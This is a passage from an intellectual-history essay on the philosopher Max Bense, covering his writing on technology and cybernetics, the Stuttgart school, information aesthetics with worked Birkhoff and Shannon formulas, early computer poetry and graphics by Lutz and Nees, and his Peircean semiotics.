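In the manifesto Bense describes philosophy as a "method of escape" from material and mental exploitation by powers that forbid doubt. The means of escape is organisation, by which he meant continually arranging and rearranging life, not an office with a hierarchy. The programme was practical from the start. An article on Bense in *Partisan Review* (1954) quoted his portrait of the modern rationalist, who "works on the world directly" instead of on statements about it. Walther later found the same philosophy in a poem Bense wrote about himself and the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov. In it Bense sets the principle of research against the principle of hope, which must be a dig at *The Principle of Hope*, the main work of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch.

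Theodor W. Adorno had reason to distrust organisation as a way to freedom. He and Max Horkheimer had written in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) that technical rationality had become the rationality of domination. They blamed technology's role in the economy more than the machines themselves. If they were right, a better organised society could easily be less free.

Hubig discusses this disagreement through Thomas Mann's novel *Doctor Faustus*, on which Adorno advised. The composer Adrian Leverkühn looks for freedom in a musical order so strict that it leaves no note to chance. The devil tells him this will fail because civilisation has already shaped the impulses he wants to express, and the finished work will belong to the culture business like any other. Leverkühn is left with fragments and lament. Hubig thinks an artist can live with that result but a scientist or an engineer cannot,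 because they have to produce something that works. He compares Bense with Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who keeps pushing his stone although he knows it will roll back. Bense likewise kept demanding a complete understanding of the technical world while knowing that finite people would never have one.

This is a decent answer to despair, but it hardly addresses domination. Sisyphus works alone, while in an organised society some people organise and others have to fit in. Bense's safeguard was to let the individual judge whether a world is habitable. He conceded that this was a paradox, since the individual must submit to administration and still be free to shape his own life within it. Bense and Adorno were closer as writers than as philosophers of technology. Bonitz follows the media theorist Christoph Ernst, who showed that Adorno's "The Essay as Form" drew at least some inspiration from Bense's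 earlier essay on the genre. Both Bense and Adorno describe the essay as a kind of experiment.

### Cybernetics, 1951–1952

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. His central idea was feedback. Von Herrmann, in *Einführung*, an introduction to cybernetics and behaviour, traces it to a 1943 article by Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to improve anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be, so a useful device predicts the path, compares its prediction with what the aircraft does, and corrects itself. The three men described such behaviour purely by what goes into an object and what comes out. This let them group a cat chasing a mouse with a machine tracking a target without claiming that cats and machines are the same kind of thing. Henry Singleton, a doctoral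 student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later built a small three-wheeled cart with photocells that could steer towards a light like a moth or flee from it like a bedbug.

Bense's response appeared in the journal *Merkur* in 1951 as "Kybernetik oder Die Metatechnik einer Maschine" ("Cybernetics, or the Metatechnics of a Machine"). He had used the word "metatechnics" a year earlier in *Literaturmetaphysik*, where he wanted theory to consider both the metatechnics of machines and the person who makes and uses them. In the *Merkur* essay he wrote that cybernetics extends technology "under the skin of the world". An observer could walk round a steam engine and consider it by itself, but Bense thought this was no longer possible because technology now drew in everything, including social life, ideology and the processes of living things. Literature, art and music were taking on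 its features as well.

This is the net of 1949 again, except that parts of it now respond to what people do. The prospect alarmed others, including the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, who reviewed Wiener's book for *Le Monde* in December 1948 and feared machines that would govern people by calculating their probable behaviour. Wiener replied that human behaviour varies too much for machines to manage.

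Bense was more hopeful in *Plakatwelt* ("Poster World"), his small 1952 book of four essays. The last essay defends what he calls the spiritual purity of technology. He writes that we made the technical world and can change it, and that how good it becomes depends on our reason and imagination. This doesn't contradict the irreversible process of 1949, since people can change the technical world even if they cannot leave it. He also predicted that cybernetics would be the queen of the sciences, in which all the others share. According to Walther, critics attacked the prediction because they did not understand it, or did not want to. The prediction came half true, in that few universities have a department of cybernetics today, but "information", "feedback" and "system" are everyday terms in biology, economics and engineering.

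### Thinking machines and the car

In 1955 Walther translated *Les machines à penser* by Louis Couffignal, who directed the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris, and Bense wrote the introduction. Couffignal described machines that add and write, then machines that read and select, and finally the universal computer, and asked whether any of them could think. According to Gunzenhäuser, the translation, *Denkmaschinen*, was the first book in German to treat the new machines as more than a matter of logic and engineering. Couffignal and Bense also taught a course on the subject in Stuttgart that year.

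Bense opened with a claim that people went on quoting, that the decisive technical event of the age was the construction of the great mathematical machines, not the invention of the atom bomb. West Germany had only a handful of electronic computers at the time, and many of its people feared nuclear war. But Bense was comparing kinds of machine, not amounts of power. The bomb released far more energy than engines and furnaces, but releasing energy was not a new purpose for technology. Computers made communication and information possible by machine, which Bense thought gave technology a new purpose and let it reach further into social and intellectual life.

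Bense wrote that the name "thinking machines" was used "perhaps with some exaggeration", but that the machines deserved it "with some right". He held that they could process information and take over work that people had regarded as a privilege of the human mind, but he did not say that they had a self. His manifesto also implies that a machine can carry out a proof in a domain that somebody has defined for it but cannot doubt, because Bense understood doubt as belonging to a finite being that knows its own condition.

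He also foresaw that the machines would make people uneasy. Blaise Pascal had placed human dignity in thought, so a machine that thinks appears to take some of that dignity away. The fear is understandable but rests on a narrow reading of Pascal, who built a calculating machine himself in the 1640s. He described a human being as a reed that *knows* it is weak and must die, and no amount of arithmetic is equivalent to that knowledge. Other writers nevertheless used Bense's comparison as a warning. Blätter (2023) reprinted an older article that quotes it under the heading "Perfected unscrupulousness", just after a passage on whether people could lose control of the robot.

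Bense later called the two kinds of machine classical and transclassical, terms that the philosopher Gotthard Günther had used in the 1950s. A classical machine produces energy and does work, while a transclassical machine processes information and produces communication. His example of a machine that does both is the car, which he discussed in a short text that the magazine *du* printed in October 1970. The contents list of his selected writings, Bense (1997), *Ausgewählte Schriften*, dates this text to 1967, and the text appeared in English as Bense (2018), *The Self, the Automobile and Technology*.

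The engine burns fuel and moves a load, so the car is a classical machine. But the driver also supplies data by turning the wheel and pressing the pedals, and the car translates this data into movement. Bense plays on the verbs "have" and "be" here. He says that I have a car but am not one, whereas I don't have a self but am one. The car has a self, namely the driver's, without being one. While the two are moving, the difference blurs, because "driving" describes what both do. Bense calls the moving car a seam at which consciousness and world constantly meet.

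This describes driving very well, but it is too broad as a test for transclassical machines, since a plough also turns the pressure of the ploughman's hands into a furrow. A computer is a clearer case, because the same calculation can run on relays, valves or transistors, and the energy it uses doesn't affect the answer. In a 1942 article that von Herrmann quotes, the German control engineer Hermann Schmidt had distinguished more sharply between a hammer, which needs our strength, skill and attention to fulfil its purpose, and an aircraft that steers and stabilises itself, which needs none of them. By Schmidt's standard the car of 1970 was unfinished, because the driver still had to steer.

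### *Ungehorsam der Ideen* and the problem of ideology

Bense called *Ungehorsam der Ideen* ("Disobedience of Ideas", 1965) a "concluding treatise on intelligence and the technical world". The German word *Intelligenz* means both the ability to think and the class of people who live by it. In 1949 he had used "technical intelligence" for someone who lives essentially by the mind and has command of theorems. The disobedience in the 1965 title is political, and his students remembered Bense himself as disobedient. One of them, Udo Bayer, wrote in the Universität Stuttgart volume that Bense set the thinking self against every form of power.

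Four years later, at the end of a book on aesthetics, Bense summed up his hopes for technology. He wrote that only worlds people have anticipated can be programmed, and that only programmable worlds can be built and be fit for humans to live in.

In *Ästhetik zwischen kritischer Theorie und Positivismus* (1986), Dieter Knoell used the ideas of Walter Benjamin, Adorno, Bense and the writer Helmut Heissenbüttel to study how aesthetics relates to politics. Readers who compare Bense with Adorno may object that Bense made technology absolute and ignored ideology. Hubig's account of Bense gives grounds to reject both criticisms. Bense held that every proof has a limited domain and asked for a limiting ethos, so he did not make technical reason absolute, and the manifesto is directed against ideologies throughout. The literary scholar Bettina Thiers treats the experimental poetry of Bense's circle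 as a form of political commitment, which would mean that his interest in technique was not a way to avoid politics.

The first half of the objection is therefore too strong. The second half depends on what one means by ideology. Bense fought creeds that claim to own the truth, both the churches' and the communists'. Critical theorists in Adorno's tradition also use the word for something less visible, the way the interests of owners and managers come to look like technical necessities. Bense was poorly equipped to criticize that kind of ideology because he described the technical world as a reality that nobody could refuse. He came closest to the problem in *Plakatwelt*, where he observed that in a world of posters the object disappears behind the commodity. In the passage that Walther quotes, he goes on to describe a new montage of the world out of functions and processes, without asking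 who is selling the commodities.

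## The Stuttgart school: journals, students and computer experiments

In the 1950s and 1960s writers, artists, mathematicians and engineers gathered around Bense, and people came to speak of a Stuttgart school or Stuttgart group, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. In the Universität Stuttgart volume, Matthias Götz, who took his doctorate there in 1982, uses the name for a way of doing philosophy. Bonitz uses it for the writers who turned to concrete poetry, which treats words and letters as visual or acoustic material. Frieder Nake, a mathematician and one of the first computer artists, felt that he belonged to the school but had come to it from outside.

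Many of them met at Bense's Monday lectures. He also ran a colloquium with members from nearly every faculty, and his students soon began teaching. In his list of the courses he attended, Gunzenhäuser included Helmar Frank alongside Bense as a teacher of information aesthetics in 1958, a year before Bense accepted Frank's doctoral thesis. Theo Lutz taught computing with Bense in 1959.

Bense could try out his theories on actual pictures in the university gallery. It belonged to the Studium Generale, and his former student Udo Bayer remembers it being on the eighth floor of an office tower. According to Walther, the gallery ran from 1958 to 1978, and Bense opened about 100 exhibitions there.

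### The journals

Bense and Elisabeth Walther founded the journal *augenblick* ("moment") in 1955. In *Augenblick. Eine Zeitschrift wider die metaphysische Behaglichkeit*, Emter traces the journal's name to Kierkegaard, whose pamphlet series of the same name had attacked the Danish state church exactly a hundred years earlier. The first volume had the subtitle "Aesthetica, Philosophica, Polemica", and *Descartes und die Folgen* came out as a supplement to the second issue. The journal appeared irregularly into the early 1960s.

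Arno Schmidt wrote for every volume, and Alfred Andersch nearly as often. The editors printed experimental writers such as Eugen Gomringer, Helmut Heißenbüttel and Reinhard Döhl. Walther translated French authors, including Francis Ponge and Nathalie Sarraute. The editors also campaigned for years to make Gertrude Stein known in Germany.

Emter shows that *augenblick*'s editors judged books by whether they could change anything, though she admits that they seldom dealt with current events. They attacked Walter Höllerer's poetry anthology *Transit*, for example, because they thought he had shut poetry away in an ideal sphere of its own. Bense had explained the principle in 1952, writing that a critic examines one book and its author, whereas a "literary opposition" attacks the foundations on which a whole culture thinks it rests. Emter therefore disagrees with the literary historian Janet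 King, who classed *augenblick* among the refined journals devoted to pure literature, and the evidence supports Emter.

In 1960 Bense and Walther started *rot* ("red"), a series of booklets that reached 62 issues by 1997. They published poems, graphics and short works of theory in it, including Bense's own *Kleine abstrakte Ästhetik* ("Little Abstract Aesthetics") of 1969.

Bense had a smaller part in *Grundlagenstudien aus Kybernetik und Geisteswissenschaft* ("Foundational Studies in Cybernetics and the Humanities"), which also began in 1960. Frank writes that it started at Bense's suggestion, though this does not necessarily mean that Bense ran it. The journal covered a broader science of communication that included Frank's cybernetic theory of teaching, and Bense had little interest in educational theory. When Felix von Cube, another of his students, took up the subject, Bense asked him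 how to spell "pedagogy".

The last of the journals was *Semiosis*, which covered semiotics and aesthetics. Walther dates its founding to 1975 and names Bense, herself, the French philosopher Gérard Deledalle and the German philosopher Klaus Oehler as its founders. Other accounts give 1976, the year of the first issue.

### Measuring beauty

Bense set out his aesthetics in four volumes called *Aesthetica*, published between 1954 and 1960, and in 1965 he combined them in one book with a new fifth part. In the first volume he described a work of art as "co-real" (*mitreal*). A painting needs a real canvas in order to exist and be seen, but its beauty is not one more property of the canvas. He also introduced a formula by the American mathematician George David Birkhoff, who had tried to measure the beauty of objects of the same family, such as polygons or vases. Birkhoff divided order by complexity:

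*M = O/C*

For a polygon, *C* is the number of straight lines on which its sides lie, and *O* is a sum of points for regular features. An upright square has a complexity of 4. It gets one point for symmetry about a vertical axis, one for looking balanced, two for looking the same after each quarter turn, and two because its sides follow a horizontal and vertical grid. That makes *O* = 6 and *M* = 6/4 = 1.5. An upright rectangle looks the same only after a half turn, so it gets one point less and its measure is 5/4 = 1.25.

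Birkhoff ranked the square first among ninety polygons. This is a strange result if the formula is supposed to measure beauty, because most people find a star or a rosette more interesting. Birkhoff treated complexity only as something that lowers a shape's score, although complexity often makes order worth looking at.

In the second volume (1956) Bense turned to information theory. The American engineer Claude Shannon had defined the average information in a message by how hard its signs are to predict:

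*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of sign *i*. If a source uses four signs equally often, its entropy *H* is 2 bits per sign. If one sign appears half the time, another a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth of the time each, *H* falls to 1.75 bits, because the next sign is easier to guess. The redundancy *R* is the fraction by which *H* falls short of its maximum, here 1 − 1.75/2 = 0.125.

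Bense built a worldview on this, arguing that physical processes tend towards an even mixture, whereas artists produce uneven and improbable arrangements. Walther illustrates the idea with a well-known German evening hymn by Matthias Claudius. "The moon has risen" is ordinary information, but the next line rhymes with it and continues its rhythm, and this added order makes the information aesthetic.

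Bense later combined the two formulas by replacing order with redundancy and complexity with statistical information, so that *M = R/H*. For the uneven source above, this gives 0.125/1.75, or about 0.07. A completely random text scores zero, which seems reasonable. But the score rises without limit as a text approaches the repetition of a single sign, so the new formula shares the old one's fault of giving monotonous texts the highest scores.

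Frank spent the academic year 1957–58 in Paris, where Bense had sent him to meet Abraham Moles, who was developing his own information aesthetics. Frank tried to combine the two theories by adding a psychology of how people take in information. Moles found the result too "dogmatic". Bense complained that it reduced aesthetics to a study of taste, but accepted it as a doctoral thesis anyway.

Frank had the better argument, since a sign is surprising only to someone who expected a different one. The same rhyme may delight a child and bore a critic. Siegfried Maser, who continued the work on Birkhoff's formula, later added a "taste vector", which Walther reports he considered indispensable.

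The fourth volume, *Programmierung des Schönen* ("Programming the Beautiful", 1960), caused the most offence, because Bense now measured works of literature in bits. Walther thinks artists did not want anyone to calculate them and critics had nothing better to offer. The formulas also leave out what a text means, which is a sound reason to object. The computer artist Georg Nees made this point affectionately in his one-line tribute for the Universität Stuttgart volume, asking what semantics had ever mattered to Bense.

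### "jetzt"

In 1961 Bense tried out his theory on a poem. He printed two versions of the text "jetzt" ("now") in the sixth number of *rot*, each with its entropy:

| Bense's heading | Value | Character of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text of high typical entropy | *S* = −0.571 | Prose very close to Hegel's |
| Text of artificially reduced entropy | *S* = −0.049 | Variations on "now" with a few small words |

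The source is a passage in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Hegel argues that anyone who points to the present moment is too late, because the "now" he points to has already gone. Bense's second version begins "now, now and not until now, now and only now" and continues in this way to the end.

Shannon's entropy is never negative, so Bense seems to have left out the minus sign in the formula. His figures probably describe word length. The physicist Wilhelm Fucks, with whom Bense had taught text statistics in 1957, compared texts by how often words of one, two or more syllables occurred. In the second version of "jetzt", all but three of roughly 120 words have one syllable. With logarithms to base ten, this distribution gives about −0.05, which agrees with the printed value. The same count gives only about −0.31 for the first version, so Bense must have calculated that figure from something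 else, perhaps a longer stretch of Hegel.

The numbers show that the second text is far more uniform than the first, but they don't measure its quality. Shuffling its words into nonsense would leave the counts unchanged. Bense held that the aesthetic character of a text lies in its departure from conventional values, but a page containing only "jetzt" would depart further, with an entropy of zero, and few people would call it the better poem. The second version is good because phrases such as "not yet", "no longer" and "only this" keep correcting one another, so the reader keeps losing hold of the moment, as Hegel said he would.

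Bense most likely wrote the poem by hand, although Bonitz writes that a Zuse Z2 computer generated it in 1959 under Bense's direction. The Z2 was a relay machine from 1940 that did not survive the war, and the computer at Stuttgart was a Z 22. In a 1959 essay that Bonitz also quotes, Bense compared the text to jazz and described it as an improvisation on a passage from Hegel.

### Lutz's sentences and Nees's drawings

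Bense never used a computer himself. The first poem from Stuttgart's Z 22 computer came out of a bet, which Theo Lutz describes in the Universität Stuttgart volume. Around 1959 the computing centre's staff were arguing about what intellectual work the machine could do. Lutz bet that it could write poetry, if a poem meant an ordered series of lines with meaningful words that nobody could predict, and he won.

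Lutz took his vocabulary from Kafka's novel *The Castle*. He stored sixteen nouns, including "castle", "stranger", "village" and "labourer", and sixteen adjectives, including "near", "late", "open" and "furious". The program then followed a few rules:

1. Choose "a", "every", "no" or "not every", a noun and an adjective at random, and join them with "is".
2. Build a second sentence in the same way.
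3. Link the two with "and", "or", "therefore" or a full stop.
4. Adjust the German endings to the gender of each noun.

One result was "Not every look is near, and no village is late." Each half has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 possible forms, and the halves can be linked in four ways, so the program could produce 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 pairs, or a little over four million.

Bense walked in with a visitor while the first poem was printing and asked what the computer was doing. When Lutz told him it was writing poetry, he replied, "Have you gone mad?" But he saw at once what the experiment meant for philosophy and wanted an article for *augenblick*, which published it in December 1959. Lutz says the poem was probably the first random one in German. Some years earlier, Christopher Strachey had programmed a computer at Manchester to write love letters in English.

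The sentences sound like Kafka mainly because Lutz chose Kafka's words. He also chose a form that sounds like an argument, so a reader looks for a reason why the village should not be late. The computer produced combinations that Lutz had not planned. This was enough for Bense, who had predicted in the second volume of *Aesthetica* an art made with random elements.

In a passage reprinted in the 1965 *Aesthetica*, Bense had also called works of art non-constructible in principle, because construction belongs to technology. This seems to rule out computer-generated art. Koji Kusabuka, who worked on computer art in Japan, was struck by the contradiction and suggested that artists could deny Bense's claim, just as mathematicians had denied Euclid's axiom about parallel lines in order to discover new geometries. Random numbers offer another way to resolve the contradiction, because the programmer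 constructs the procedure but not the particular picture, which he may not recognise when he sees it.

Georg Nees, a mathematician at Siemens in Erlangen, wrote programs that made pictures on a drawing machine. He showed them at Bense's gallery in February 1965, in one of the first exhibitions of computer graphics. Issue 19 of *rot* accompanied the exhibition and contained Nees's graphics and Bense's essay "Projekte generativer Ästhetik" ("Projects of Generative Aesthetics"). One program placed eight points at random inside a small square, joined them with a closed line and repeated the procedure in the next square until the sheet was full. The figures were clearly related, but no two were alike.

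Bense discussed Nees's graphics again in the fifth part of *Aesthetica* and called such work "artificial art". He used the term "generative aesthetics" for a theory of judging finished works that also gives rules for making new ones. This use of his ideas has lasted better than the measurements. Nees's drawings show that a simple rule and some chance can produce a picture worth looking at, which viewers can see without calculating *M*.

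### Students and associates

Frank, Gunzenhäuser and Nees were formally doctoral students. Frank took his degree in 1959 and became a professor in Berlin in 1963 on the basis of a book about cybernetics and teaching. Gunzenhäuser's 1962 thesis used information theory to develop Birkhoff's measure, and Walther credits him and Lutz with the early computer texts. Nees completed a thesis on computer graphics in 1969, several years after his exhibition.

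Nake, an associate, already had a doctorate in mathematics when he asked Bense to supervise a second one, on something to do with computer art. Bense told him to come back some time, but Nake never did. He and Nees showed their computer graphics together at Wendelin Niedlich's bookshop in Stuttgart. Later, as a professor, Nake taught that computer science was a technical kind of semiotics.

Döhl and Heißenbüttel were writers with careers of their own. Döhl taught literature at the university and made visual poems. His best known is an apple shape filled with the word "Apfel", with the word "Wurm" ("worm") appearing once. In 1964 he and Bense wrote "Zur Lage" ("On the Situation"), the closest the group came to a manifesto. Heißenbüttel worked for the radio in Stuttgart and wrote in *augenblick* about Gertrude Stein's reduced language. He also read to Group 47, the most influential circle of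 writers in West Germany, which was sceptical of him and never invited Bense. Its organiser, Hans Werner Richter, apologised to Bense in 1954 with the excuse that people overlooked Stuttgart.

Elisabeth Walther fits neither group. She wrote her habilitation thesis under Bense, edited *augenblick*, *rot* and *Semiosis* with him and contributed to his books. Nake has suggested that many of the ideas came from her, which is plausible for semiotics. The two taught modern sign theory in 1960, and her name comes first in Gunzenhäuser's list. Bense's *theorie der texte* (1962) contains a chapter by her on the semiotics of texts, and in 1967 she published a German selection of Peirce's writings. She had also translated much of the French literature that Bense wrote about.

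The suggestion is weaker for the rest of his work. Bense was writing about mathematics and art twelve years before he met Walther, and Frank, who was there, describes information aesthetics as Bense's theory. Walther's own surveys are inconclusive, since she nearly always gives Bense the credit and seldom mentions her own part. She and Bense taught, edited and travelled together for over forty years, and they may not have known which of them thought of what.

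### Ulm, Hamburg and Brazil

Bense also taught at the Hochschule für Gestaltung in Ulm, a new school of design, from about 1954 to 1958. Its first rector was the Swiss artist Max Bill, whose work Bense discussed throughout *Aesthetica*. Bense was a visiting professor at the art college in Hamburg in the late 1950s and again in 1966–67. These posts suited his theory because designers have to decide how a thing should look before it exists.

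Bense travelled to Brazil several times in the early 1960s to lecture, usually in French, but held no permanent post there. On these visits he got to know the Noigandres group, concrete poets from São Paulo whose work he published in *rot*. In 1965 he wrote a book about the country, *Brasilianische Intelligenz*.

### From information to signs

Bense had used the word "sign" since the 1930s, but for a long time he took his theory of signs from the American philosopher Charles Morris, who held that a work of art is an icon, a sign that resembles its object. Peirce's name first appears in the third volume of *Aesthetica* (1958). *Semiotik* (1967) was Bense's first book on the general theory of signs, and from then on he worked mainly with Peirce's ideas. When a student asked him to autograph a copy of the book in 1976, he wrote "for non-use" in it because he had published two newer ones.

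For Peirce, a sign has three parts. At a red traffic light, the medium is the red colour, the object is the order to stop, and the interpretant is what the driver understands by it. Bense wrote this as *Z = f(M, O, I)*. Peirce divided each part into three types, and Bense gave each type a pair of digits. The first digit gives the part (1 for medium, 2 for object, 3 for interpretant) and the second gives the type. For example, an icon is 2.1, and an index, which points to its object, is 2.2. A complete sign has the form 3.*a* 2.*b* 1.*c*, where *a* may not be greater than *b*, nor *b* greater than *c*. Ten combinations satisfy this rule.

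In *Zeichen und Design* ("Sign and Design", 1971) Bense applied the system to advertising and industrial products. The Chinese scholar Xu Hengchun later translated the book and published it in one volume with Walther's introduction to semiotics. Some scholars wrote to Xu that they considered the volume of rare scientific value. By 1979, in *Die Unwahrscheinlichkeit des Ästhetischen* ("The Improbability of the Aesthetic"), Bense had given up Morris's view that art is always an icon and assigned art to a single class of sign, 3.1 2.2 1.3.

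Bense chose this class for its symmetry. Reversing all the digits of 3.*a* 2.*b* 1.*c* gives *c*.1 *b*.2 *a*.3. The two are identical only when *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, so 3.1 2.2 1.3 is the only one of the ten classes that reads the same in both directions. Bense took the reversed form to describe the reality that a sign represents. He concluded that the sign and its reality coincide only in this class, and he called this property *Eigenrealität*, or self-reality. He assigned art, number and the sign itself to the class.

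Walther regards this as proof of what Bense had guessed in his first book, that art, mathematics and signs belong together. The symmetry exists, but it follows from the way Bense numbered the parts and doesn't show that paintings or poems belong to this class. Peirce's example of the class was a demonstrative pronoun such as "this". The word "now" also fits, whether it appears in Bense's poem or in a railway announcement.

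Bense kept working on the idea until shortly before his death. Walther published Bense's last book, *Die Eigenrealität der Zeichen* ("The Self-Reality of Signs"), in 1992. In it he connected self-reality with *Daseinsrelativität*, the concept he had taken from Scheler for his thesis.
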